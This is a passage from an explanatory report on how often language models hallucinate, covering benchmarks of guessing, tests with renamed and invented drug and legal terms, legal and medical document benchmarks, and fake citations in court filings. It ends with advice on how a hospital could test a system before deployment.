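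The rate varied more between models than between fields, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Knowledge may not be the only reason. The instructions told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 citations and Haiku 6,834, so GPT-5-mini may have done better partly by leaving out papers it was unsure of.

### Ignorance and guessing

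A model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge and answers anyway. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures these two failures separately. The model gets specialist questions in areas including health, law and business, with no documents or search tools, and instructions to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

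*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The test's *hallucination rate* is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

This is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. It differs from a fabrication rate because the questions do have answers. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is therefore

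(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, released version 1.1 with 3,000 questions in October 2026, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Among leading models, the hallucination rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Astra still had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

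The table combines these results with the published net scores, which are the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's accuracy, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate and all the figures for wrong answers are calculated, so they are approximate.

| Model | Correct (% of all questions) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | 2 |
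| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 50 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 57 | 12 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Argon answers far fewer questions correctly than either and gives the fewest wrong answers of the four. If a false drug dose is far more harmful than no dose, Argon could be the safest choice for questions the record doesn't cover, even though it would leave about half of them unanswered.

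How often models guess can also change with little change in what they know. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four points. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8% on version 1.1. A model is more likely to lack the answer when a fact is rare, but these results suggest that training strongly influences whether it then guesses.

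The test doesn't show whether a given model guesses more about rare facts than common ones, because nobody has counted how often the test's facts appear in training text. PhantomBench and other experiments with invented terms test guessing about unfamiliar words more directly. The hallucination rate also covers different questions for each model, because it includes only those the model failed to answer correctly. These were 21% of the questions for Fable 5.2, probably among the hardest, and 52% for Argon.

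How reliable Claude Haiku 4.5 appears depends heavily on the choice of denominator. It was one of the worst models in the citation audit, yet Jackson and colleagues classed it as relatively reliable, with an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Those figures mean that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. If few of its answers were partly correct, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Similarly, more than half of its citations failed the audit's check.

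## Experiments with rare, renamed and invented terms

Counts of training text leave some doubt about whether rarity itself causes errors, because rare facts may differ from common ones in other ways. Some researchers therefore change the term itself. They may replace a drug's usual name with a less common one, which keeps the right answer the same and so separates the effect of the name from the model's knowledge of the drug. Or they may ask trap questions about a drug that doesn't exist. In the hospital example, a tester could ask the same question about ostravidine and about Ostrivex, its brand name, then ask about an invented drug, "ostracillin".

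### The same drug under another name

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names, such as ibuprofen with Advil, in questions from two medical exam benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions whose wording became inaccurate or ambiguous, leaving a 726-question test called RABBITS (*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*). Brand names were less common than generic ones in the public training collections that the researchers searched, so the swap usually replaced a common term with a rarer one.

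Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama 3 70B, one of the stronger open models of the time, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. But the larger models scored over 97% on a separate test of matching brand names to generic names. Apparently, a model can match Advil to ibuprofen and still make less use of its information about ibuprofen when a question uses the name "Advil".

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised some of the original questions. They found overlapping text in Dolma, a public training corpus, for 99% of MedQA test questions and 34% of MedMCQA test questions. If memorised wording were the whole explanation, the swap should have lowered scores more on MedQA, but it lowered them more on MedMCQA. The cause of the drop is therefore still unclear.

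Later experiments swapped other kinds of words. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", and reports that medical models generally tolerate simple changes like this. It used older models, including GPT-3.5. Another of its swaps replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to listen), which changes the meaning, so a changed answer may not be a mistake.

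*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with ordinary vocabulary. GPT-4o mini rewrote school-maths questions in commoner and rarer words, and three annotators kept only the versions that they all agreed had the same meaning. Accuracy was about eight points lower with the rarer wording:

| Model | Rarer wording (% correct) | Commoner wording (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7 | 68.7 |
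| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 88.8 |

The instructions specified "less common, more complex words", so complexity may account for some of the gap. DeepSeek-V3's scores are also strangely low. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, scored higher than both on questions from the same source in the padding experiments, so something else about the set-up probably made these questions harder. The comparison supports using plain wording in prompts, but it provides little evidence about specialist terms, which often have no common synonym.

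### Building terms that do not exist

An early test of invented terms was *HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2024). GPT-3.5 made up terms on 20 popular topics, such as "turbo-jump dribble" for basketball, and the researchers kept those that did not appear in a Google search. Each question combined one of these terms with a real one, such as "alley-oop". The models' scores ranged from 3% to 11%, with GPT-3.5 at 5.7%. An answer also failed if it mishandled the real term or omitted either term, so GPT-3.5 did not necessarily invent something in the other 94% of its answers. On questions with two real terms, it gave valid answers only 70% of the time.

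Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger test, *PHANTOMBENCH*, without using a language model to invent the terms. Their program starts with lists of real medical, scientific and legal terms. It joins pieces of different words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with real or blended words, which can turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". A similar method produces names of events and creative works, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

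The program then searches for each candidate in Dolma, which has 2.6 trillion tokens, and discards any that appears even once. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. After further trimming to avoid repetitive names, 62,411 remained.

Some questions ask whether the thing exists, while others assume it does and ask what it means, when it began or where it comes from. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies each response by whether it abstains. On a sample of responses, its labels matched human judgments about as well as people matched one another. The *hallucination rate* here is the share of responses that do not abstain, so it is a fabrication rate.

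Across six small open models, the average rate was 16.2% when the question asked about existence and 33.4% when it asked about meaning. Gemma 3 12B raised both averages considerably. Without it, they would be about 10% and 23%. The researchers also tested other models on a sample of 1,060 terms, with these hallucination rates:

| Model | Does it exist? (%) | What does it mean? (%) | When? (%) | Where? (%) |
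|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |

Most of these models could often identify unfamiliar terms, but were much less likely to do so when the question assumed the terms existed. A clerk who finds an unknown drug name in a record should therefore ask a model whether the drug exists before asking what it treats.

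The rates for meaning may include some reasonable answers counted as hallucinations. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a model might reasonably explain it as a skin reaction to the drug. That answer would count as a hallucination unless the model added enough caution. Some other failures are plainly inventions, such as Gemma 3's account of a "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York.

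Abstention doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses in which models had correctly abstained and found false or invented details about related things in 11 of them. Models also sometimes answered about a similar real term without mentioning that they had switched terms. If the term were a drug name, the model could give the dose of a different medicine.

### Invented terms as a stand-in for rare ones

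Invented terms are useful for testing because the tester needs no answer key, but it is less clear whether they predict how a model treats real but rare terms. Jung and Gonen compared invented terms with real terms and names that appeared in Dolma at most 15 times, and with common ones that appeared at least 500 times. They calculated abstention rates separately for terms and names across eight models and four types of question, which gave 64 combinations.

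Abstention rates on invented items correlated more strongly with those on rare items (0.777) than with those on common ones (0.306). The mix of abstention styles, which included stating that a term was unknown, suggesting a likely misspelling and asking for context, was also more similar for invented and rare items. On a scale from 0 (identical mix) to 1 (no overlap), the median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare items and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

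The correlation is good evidence that a model which rarely abstains on invented terms will rarely abstain on rare ones. It doesn't show that the model's answers about rare terms are false, because it is based on how often models abstained, not on whether their answers were correct. A model that explains a rare disease correctly and one that makes up the symptoms would get the same score. The correlation also compares whole groups of questions, so it can't predict how a model will respond to a single drug name.

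A low rate on invented terms can also come from general caution, as it can on trap questions in long documents. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B abstained most often on invented items, but they also tended to abstain more on common ones.

### Larger, newer and specialised models

The main results come from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, but larger models didn't reliably do better. In the Qwen3 family, the rate on questions about meaning fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a higher rate on those questions than four of the six small models. Jung and Gonen did not test any Claude or GPT-6 model, so their results can't show how the strongest commercial models behave.

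Web search helps. When using commercial chat products, Jung and Gonen noticed that the products often abstained after searching, probably because the search found nothing, though they did not measure this. But a search may still return a few unhelpful pages for a rare term, and a hospital may not allow a system that handles patient records to search the web at all.

A model trained further on medical or legal text might be expected to recognise a fake term in its own field. The results were mixed:

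| Field | General model | Hallucination rate (%) | Specialised version | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90.1 | MedGemma 4B | 47.2 |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 66.8 | BioMistral 7B | 76.0 |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 63.8 | SaulLM 7B | 89.7 |

MedGemma nearly halved its base model's rate of failing to abstain, but it still failed almost half the time. SaulLM, a legal model, did much worse than its base model. The published comparison doesn't include these models' abstention rates on real terms, so MedGemma may have become better at recognising fake terms or may abstain more often on all terms.

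A specialised model can look better than it is when tested only on real terms. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a drug was effective for a condition and recorded whether they treated the drug as real. Among real drugs whose names had little effect on its answers, Meditron3, a medical version of Qwen 2.5 7B, treated 83% as real, compared with 62% for Qwen itself. A test with only real drugs would have ranked Meditron3 first, but it also accepted most invented names, including meaningless strings.

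### Guessing from the end of a name

Many drug names have a standard ending that indicates their class. A reader who has never heard of ampicillin may guess from "-cillin" that it is an antibiotic. Mo and colleagues tested whether language models take the same shortcut by comparing three kinds of name:

- a real drug, such as ampicillin
- an invented beginning with a real ending, such as dimicillin
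- an invented beginning and ending, such as dimiglimto

The ten models generally accepted names like dimicillin more often than names like dimiglimto. Some even treated "tablecillin" as a medicine. When models accepted an invented drug, most gave no sign of doubt. The researchers checked 70 such responses and found that 79% contained information they could trace to real drugs.

They also measured how much of a model's response to a real drug comes from the ending alone. Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The real ending raises the probability by 0.6 and the whole name raises it by 0.8, so the *affix score* is

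(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

The published score averages this over ten invented variants of each drug. Similar scores measure the effect of the beginning alone and of the complete name. For 653 real drugs, the open model OLMo 3 7B gave these results:

| Main influence on the answer | Choosing a definition (% of drugs) | Questions about treating a condition (% of drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Little difference from a meaningless name | 59 | 51 |
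| Ending | 18 | 12 |
| Complete name | 18 | 26 |
| Beginning, or a mixture | 5 | 10 |

For more than half the drugs, the model showed little sign of having learned the name. When it relied on a name's ending, it sometimes confused one drug with another. For example, it described antazoline, an antihistamine, as working like naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. A model that had no information about ostravidine might similarly classify it as an antiviral because the name resembles lamivudine and zidovudine.

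Rarity seems to encourage this shortcut, but only weakly. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that when the model chose a definition, its answers depended more on the name's ending for drugs that were rarer in training. The correlation between a drug's frequency and its affix score was −0.21. For questions about treating a condition, the correlation was −0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. The influence of the complete name rose weakly with frequency in both tasks.

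### Names taught by further training

An organisation could try to solve the problem by training a model on its own vocabulary. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, S. Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. They then tested 39 function and parameter names that were probably new to it. They called a name "common" if a reader could work out its purpose, as with `cancel_job`, and "specific" if not, as with `improve`.

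Only names that passed one test went on to the next:

| Test | Common names passed | Specific names passed |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the name refers to | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Give the name for a described task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick the name from a list of similar ones | 1 of 9 | – |

Porwal and colleagues correctly report 0% retrieval for entities with uncommon names, but only three names reached that test. "Uncommon" here means that the name gives no clue to what the function does. "Improve", for example, is an ordinary English word. The experiment instead supports the conclusion that the model mostly guessed from the names and learned little about the functions themselves.

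The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. The model chose the right name from a list of five only once in nine tries, while random guessing would be right about twice. Yet it answered about 80% of the ordinary test questions correctly, because many closely resembled its training questions. An organisation that checked its model only on familiar questions would miss this weakness. The dataset was small and fine-tuning changed only about 1% of the parameters, so the result is a poor guide to more extensive training.

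### Unusual tokens or unfamiliar words

Invented words used in tests tend to be both rare and split into tokens in unusual ways. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that a common type of tokenizer tends to split made-up words into more tokens than real ones. Splitting can also cause errors by itself. In *Say Anything but This* (2026), models failed to recognise the same word when it was encoded as different tokens.

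*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these causes. Its main test swaps two equally rare words between sentences. For example, it turns "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" into "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model passes if it assigns the original sentences higher probability, and guessing would score 50%. Small models trained on 100 million words were 29 percentage points less accurate on words that appeared once in training than on words that appeared at least 512 times.

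The researchers then trained versions of one small model with different tokenizers. One tokenizer kept every word whole as a single token, but that version's accuracy still fell to the level of guessing on words it had seen once among 100 million. Another split every word into single letters, which treats rare and common words alike, and that version also did substantially worse on rare words. Rare words are therefore harder for the model even when they are not split unusually.

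Splitting words into familiar pieces may sometimes help. The versions that did this performed better on the rarest words than the whole-word version trained on the same 100 million words, perhaps because the pieces carry some meaning. However, these models have only about 125 million parameters, and the test measures whether they understand words, not whether they invent facts.

Results from the larger models also suggest that odd splitting isn't the main cause of fabrication. Mo and colleagues found no significant link between how a tokenizer divided a drug's name and how much the model relied on the name's ending. PhantomBench includes one list of coined words, such as "Clutterine", and another of disease phrases, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". Across the six small models, the average hallucination rate on questions about meaning was 22% for the coined words and 47% for the disease phrases.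 The lists differ in other ways, but if unusual tokens were the main cause, the coined words should have produced more hallucinations. Terms that looked more plausible also tended to produce more hallucinations, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

Rare tokens may still make it harder for a model to copy from a document. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Niu and colleagues in which the attention heads that copy earlier text worked less well on rare tokens. This need not stop a model from copying the dose of ostravidine on page 212, because a rare name can consist of common tokens. The experiments with renamed and invented terms all used short questions or single sentences, so they don't show whether an unfamiliar drug name causes more errors in a 300-page record than in a short text.

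Adding information about an unfamiliar term can help. When Algayres and colleagues put a training sentence containing the rare word before each test sentence, accuracy rose by about five points on the rarest words, though it usually fell on more common words. *ColdDDI* (2026) tested a small fine-tuned model on predicting drug interactions. Adding a description of each drug to its name raised the model's score from 0.685 to 0.734, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores varied by nearly 0.03 between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A clerk asking about ostravidine could likewise paste in a short description from a trusted drug reference.

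## Studies of legal, medical and financial document work

Lawyers, doctors and financial analysts work with long documents full of specialist terms. Studies that test AI systems on this work show how often the systems fail, but rarely show whether length or vocabulary causes the failures.

### Questions about case law

The best-known figures on legal hallucination come from short questions with no document attached. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models, all from 2023 or earlier, about a random sample of US federal court cases. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases. This fits the studies of training text, although a case's prominence is only a rough guide to how often it appears in that text.

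Commercial legal research tools search a database and give the results to a model. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to three of these tools in *Hallucination-Free?* and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

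Many of the errors concerned real cases. Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court had established a rule in *Robers v. United States* when the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented the decision *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support the case that had overturned it. That error resembles answering "40 mg" from page 64 of the hospital record, because in both the text is genuine but a later text replaced it.

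UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the 17–33% range in the present tense in June 2026. But Magesh and colleagues used GPT-4 as their comparison model, so the range is a poor guide to current products. Neither legal study varied document length.

### Legal work from client files

Newer tests give a model the documents. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark that Harvey, a legal AI company, released in May 2026. In each task, the model receives an instruction and a client's file and must produce a finished piece of work. In one task, the model must write a report on the clauses in a company's contracts that apply if the company changes owner.

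Artificial Analysis runs its own version, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. At first, a model passed a task only if its work met every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed the most tasks, 14.2%, although it met 93.6% of the individual criteria, and that 13 of the 28 models passed none.

A report can meet every criterion and still contain an invention. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, therefore also checks the work against the client's documents. A task earns nothing if it contains a *material* hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Three AI models act as judges. These are results for six models at their highest reasoning setting:

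| Model | Score (%) | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8 | 94.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0 | 93.8 | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1 | 95.5 | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4 | 91.2 | 0.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9 | 96.0 | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2 | 91.0 | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, met the most criteria of the six but also had by far the highest number of material hallucinations, more than 50 times as many as Astra for Law. It would have ranked first on a test that only checked whether the work covered the required points.

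The best models now fail mostly for reasons other than hallucination. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so at most about 3% of its tasks contained one. It still fell short of full credit on most of the remaining tasks because it missed at least one criterion.

These results also differ sharply from those of memory tests. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had similarly high hallucination rates. When given client documents, Astra produced about one material hallucination in every 17 tasks, and Fable 5.2 about three in every four. A model's tendency to guess from memory therefore does not reliably predict how closely it will follow a document.

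The leaderboard doesn't list document lengths, so it can't show whether models hallucinate more on longer client files. Vals AI also runs Harvey's benchmark with a different set-up, and warns that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

### Invented citations in court

Court cases show that hallucinations cause harm outside tests. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers with limited access to federal case law used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes this case and lists mainly decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.

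The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth quarter had 117 by that date. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very large.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if cases are assigned to quarters by decision date. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at about 712 cases on 29 December 2025, so more than 200 of the earlier cases seem to have been added after that date. Cases from recent quarters will probably be added late too.

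Individual cases are most useful for showing how false text gets past a reviewer. Cronkite News (2025) reported on an Arizona appeal over Social Security benefits in which 12 of the 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three nonexistent cases had case numbers and the initials of real judges, so they looked genuine to anyone who didn't check them.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and did not verify its citations. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that after the other side pointed out invented quotations, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The cited cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have caught the problem. Brinsa also notes that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and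 that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, likewise finds that court orders, ethics opinions and training courses have not stopped false citations.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from cases like these, because the database leaves out false citations that went unnoticed and the number of filings that involved AI is unknown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of summer associates (law students working at firms) who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. If use is growing that fast generally, the error rate may be falling faster than the number of cases. However, the survey did not cover people representing themselves, who account for most of the recorded cases.

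*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were hallucinated. Unlike the court data, the audit included correct references, so it can give the share that were false. A similar audit of court filings would need to check a random sample, including filings that no judge had criticised.

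The cases also do not show that length or vocabulary caused the errors. Social Science Space found that the model was not identified in most incidents up to mid-December 2025. Charlotin records the type of error and, where known, the AI tool, but not the length of the input. In *Mata*, the lawyers asked ChatGPT to find cases, so long-context degradation is unlikely to explain the errors.

### Patient records of different lengths

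Medical studies offer better evidence on length, though most compare different patients. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) grouped clinical decisions by the length of the patient's earlier record, and accuracy fell steadily from the shortest group to the longest. An AI judge also compared six models' reasons with the evidence for the correct decision. The models used less of that evidence when records were longer. But patients with long records may have more complicated illnesses, which would make the decisions harder regardless of record length.

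*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows the difference between long inputs and inputs too long for the model. The records ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens.

| Model | Correct, shortest quarter of records (%) | Correct, longest quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6 | 92.6 |
| Llama-Poro-2 70B | 92.6 | 6.2 |
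| Llama-Poro-2 8B | 74.5 | 0.9 |

The first two models lost only a few points. The Poro models collapsed on records that exceeded their supported input length, which could reflect poor length generalisation or software that cut the records short. The study includes the caveat that the quarters contained different patients and questions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 92.6% to 6.2%.

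Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, pointed out that clinical notes often exceeded even the extended context windows of the time.

*LongHealth* (2025), a test on long clinical documents, concluded that models were not accurate enough for reliable clinical use, especially when they had to recognise that information was missing. The clerk's question about a blood level that the laboratory never measured poses this problem. The journal version appeared in September 2025, so the conclusion does not cover models released in 2026.

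### A medical test with extra pages

Wisedocs, a company that works on medical claims documents, built a test that varies length without changing the patient. *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes ten artificial cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each made up of 50 to 150 medical summaries. Simple questions cover facts such as the date of an injury, while hard ones cover matters such as why a patient has not returned to work. Some prompts combine a question that the record answers with a trap question, such as one about a referral that never took place, so a model can't pass by declining to answer both.

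Wisedocs then mixed in pages of unrelated medical and administrative forms, at ratios such as four extra pages for every real one. Accuracy fell only slightly across the models, with the biggest losses in smaller commercial models with reasoning turned off. This is the best medical evidence here on length itself, because the questions and the facts stay the same. It probably understates the difficulty of a real record, because the extra forms were irrelevant rather than misleading, unlike the old dose on page 64, which a model might mistake for the answer.

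Before Wisedocs added forms, the shortest cases had the lowest accuracy, the reverse of the pattern in *ObGynLongBench*. Comparing records of different natural lengths can therefore make length look harmful or helpful, depending on which patients have the long records.

Artificial Analysis now runs *MLCR-AA*, a version of Wisedocs' MLCR with 60 private questions, each asked three times. An answer passes only if it is accurate, meaning nothing in it contradicts the record, and complete, meaning it includes all the important points. In August 2026, Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* reported that 93.7% of GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were accurate but only 33.9% were complete. On the latest *MLCR-AA* leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy, at 98.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall pass rate, at 43.9%. As in the legal test, leading models now leave things out far more often than they state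 something false.

Claude Fable 5 led in August with a pass rate of 64.4%, so the latest scores are lower. A change in the questions or the grading is a more likely explanation than every newer model being that much worse.

The grading also depends on AI judges. In a calibration sample, Claude and GPT judges at first agreed about accuracy in only 12.9% of cases. Clearer instructions and direct comparison with the source record raised agreement to 62.3%. The remaining disagreement makes the leaderboard's accuracy figures less exact than their decimal places suggest. The leaderboard also does not give a separate fabrication rate for trap questions.

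### Financial documents

The evidence on finance is less direct. Harvey's legal tasks include capital markets, tax, bankruptcy and company mergers, but each area of law has only five tasks, too few for a reliable error rate. In AA-LCR, a test from Artificial Analysis (2025), models read about 100,000 tokens from several documents and combine information from different places. Leading models from mid-2024 got less than half of such questions right, according to Wisedocs. However, AA-LCR covers knowledge work in general, so its scores are not error rates for company filings.

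Financial filings pose the same kinds of difficulty as the hospital record. For example, a later filing may correct a revenue figure, or a user may ask about the profit of a division that the company does not report separately. The medical and legal results suggest that a leading model would be more likely to leave out an important point than to make up a number, but this is an inference from other professions.

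### Long texts in other languages

Studies of languages with less training text seem relevant to rare terms. In his Aalto University thesis, *Finding Multiple Needles in Finnish Haystacks*, Ristimäki (2025) tested three commercial models on 100,000 to a million tokens of Finnish Wikipedia. The models were very accurate at extracting facts but failed more often on questions that needed arithmetic or several steps of logic, especially in longer texts. He did not test them on legal or medical documents, but consultants he interviewed who install AI systems in those fields said that the results matched their experience and that the models handled Finnish better than they had expected.

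Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* that models effectively use less than 30% of their claimed context length in multilingual settings. They tested one small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, on artificial stories in seven languages, with questions such as where a character had left a football. The model performed worse in languages with less training text, particularly when it had to combine facts or recognise that information was missing.

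The 30% figure depends heavily on the threshold. The model's best score without any filler was 59.8%, and Hengle and colleagues treated a length as effective if accuracy stayed within 30% of that, or above about 41.9%. These are the average scores across all seven languages when the model wrote out its reasoning:

| Input (tokens) | Whole text (%) | Passages found by a search tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
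| 2,000 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| 16,000 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| 32,000 | 38.2 | 43.9 |
| 64,000 | 28.5 | 41.6 |
| 128,000 | 25.3 | 41.4 |

With the search tool, the effective length was 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the model's window. But the score at 128,000 tokens missed the threshold by only half a point, so the whole window would have counted as effective with a threshold of 41%. The fall from 48.1% to 25.3% without the search tool is much stronger evidence of degradation, though only for one old and very small model.

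Language is also a different variable from specialist vocabulary. Translating a text into Finnish changes every word, the grammar, and often the number of tokens, whereas a rare drug name such as ostravidine changes one term in a text that may otherwise be ordinary. Most words in a Finnish news story are common in Finnish, but ostravidine would be rare in any language. A model could therefore process Finnish well and have learned nothing about ostravidine, or the reverse.

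### Length and vocabulary together

None of these studies varies document length and the rarity of terms together while keeping everything else the same. The studies that come closest change one or the other:

| Evidence | Changes length alone | Changes rarity of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wisedocs' extra pages | Yes | No |
| Hengle and colleagues | Yes | No, but changes the language |
| *ObGynLongBench* | No, the patients differ too | Not separately |
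| RIKER | No, longer sets add more documents | No |
| PhantomBench's medical and legal terms | No, the questions are short | Yes |

Researchers cannot separate the effects of record length and unusual drugs using ordinary records, because a patient with a 300-page record has probably also taken more unusual drugs than one with a 20-page record.

A proper experiment would need four versions of the hospital record: the 20-page extract and the full 300 pages, each with the drug named either ostravidine or something familiar. The doses and questions would stay the same. Suppose that, on trap questions, a model fabricates 2% of the time with the familiar name in the extract, 5% with ostravidine in the extract and 6% with the familiar name in the full record. If the two effects added up, the rate for ostravidine in the full record would be 9%. A rate of 20% would suggest that length and unfamiliar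 terms strengthen each other's effects.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. With 100 different trap questions per version, the standard error on that 11-point excess would be about five points, so the experiment could easily miss a smaller interaction. Until someone runs it, the claim that specialist terms become more dangerous in longer documents is plausible but untested.

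## How to test a system before deployment

A hospital can't learn from published scores how often its own system will fail on its own records, because the product may search or shorten a record before the model receives it, and the hospital's drug names and questions will differ from those in any benchmark. The hospital can build its own test by combining padding, trap questions and term swaps, which researchers have mostly used separately. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, gives a general procedure, but the hospital has to add the parts about length and vocabulary.

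### Documents of controlled length

The hospital should first find out how long its documents are. It could draw 200 recent records at random and count their tokens with the model's own tokenizer. Suppose the median is 15,000 tokens, one record in twenty exceeds 150,000, and the longest has 270,000. Sensible test lengths would then be 15,000, 50,000, 150,000, 270,000 and 400,000 tokens, the last because future records may be longer. The hospital should also test one input that exceeds the product's limit, to see whether the product gives an error or silently drops part of the record.

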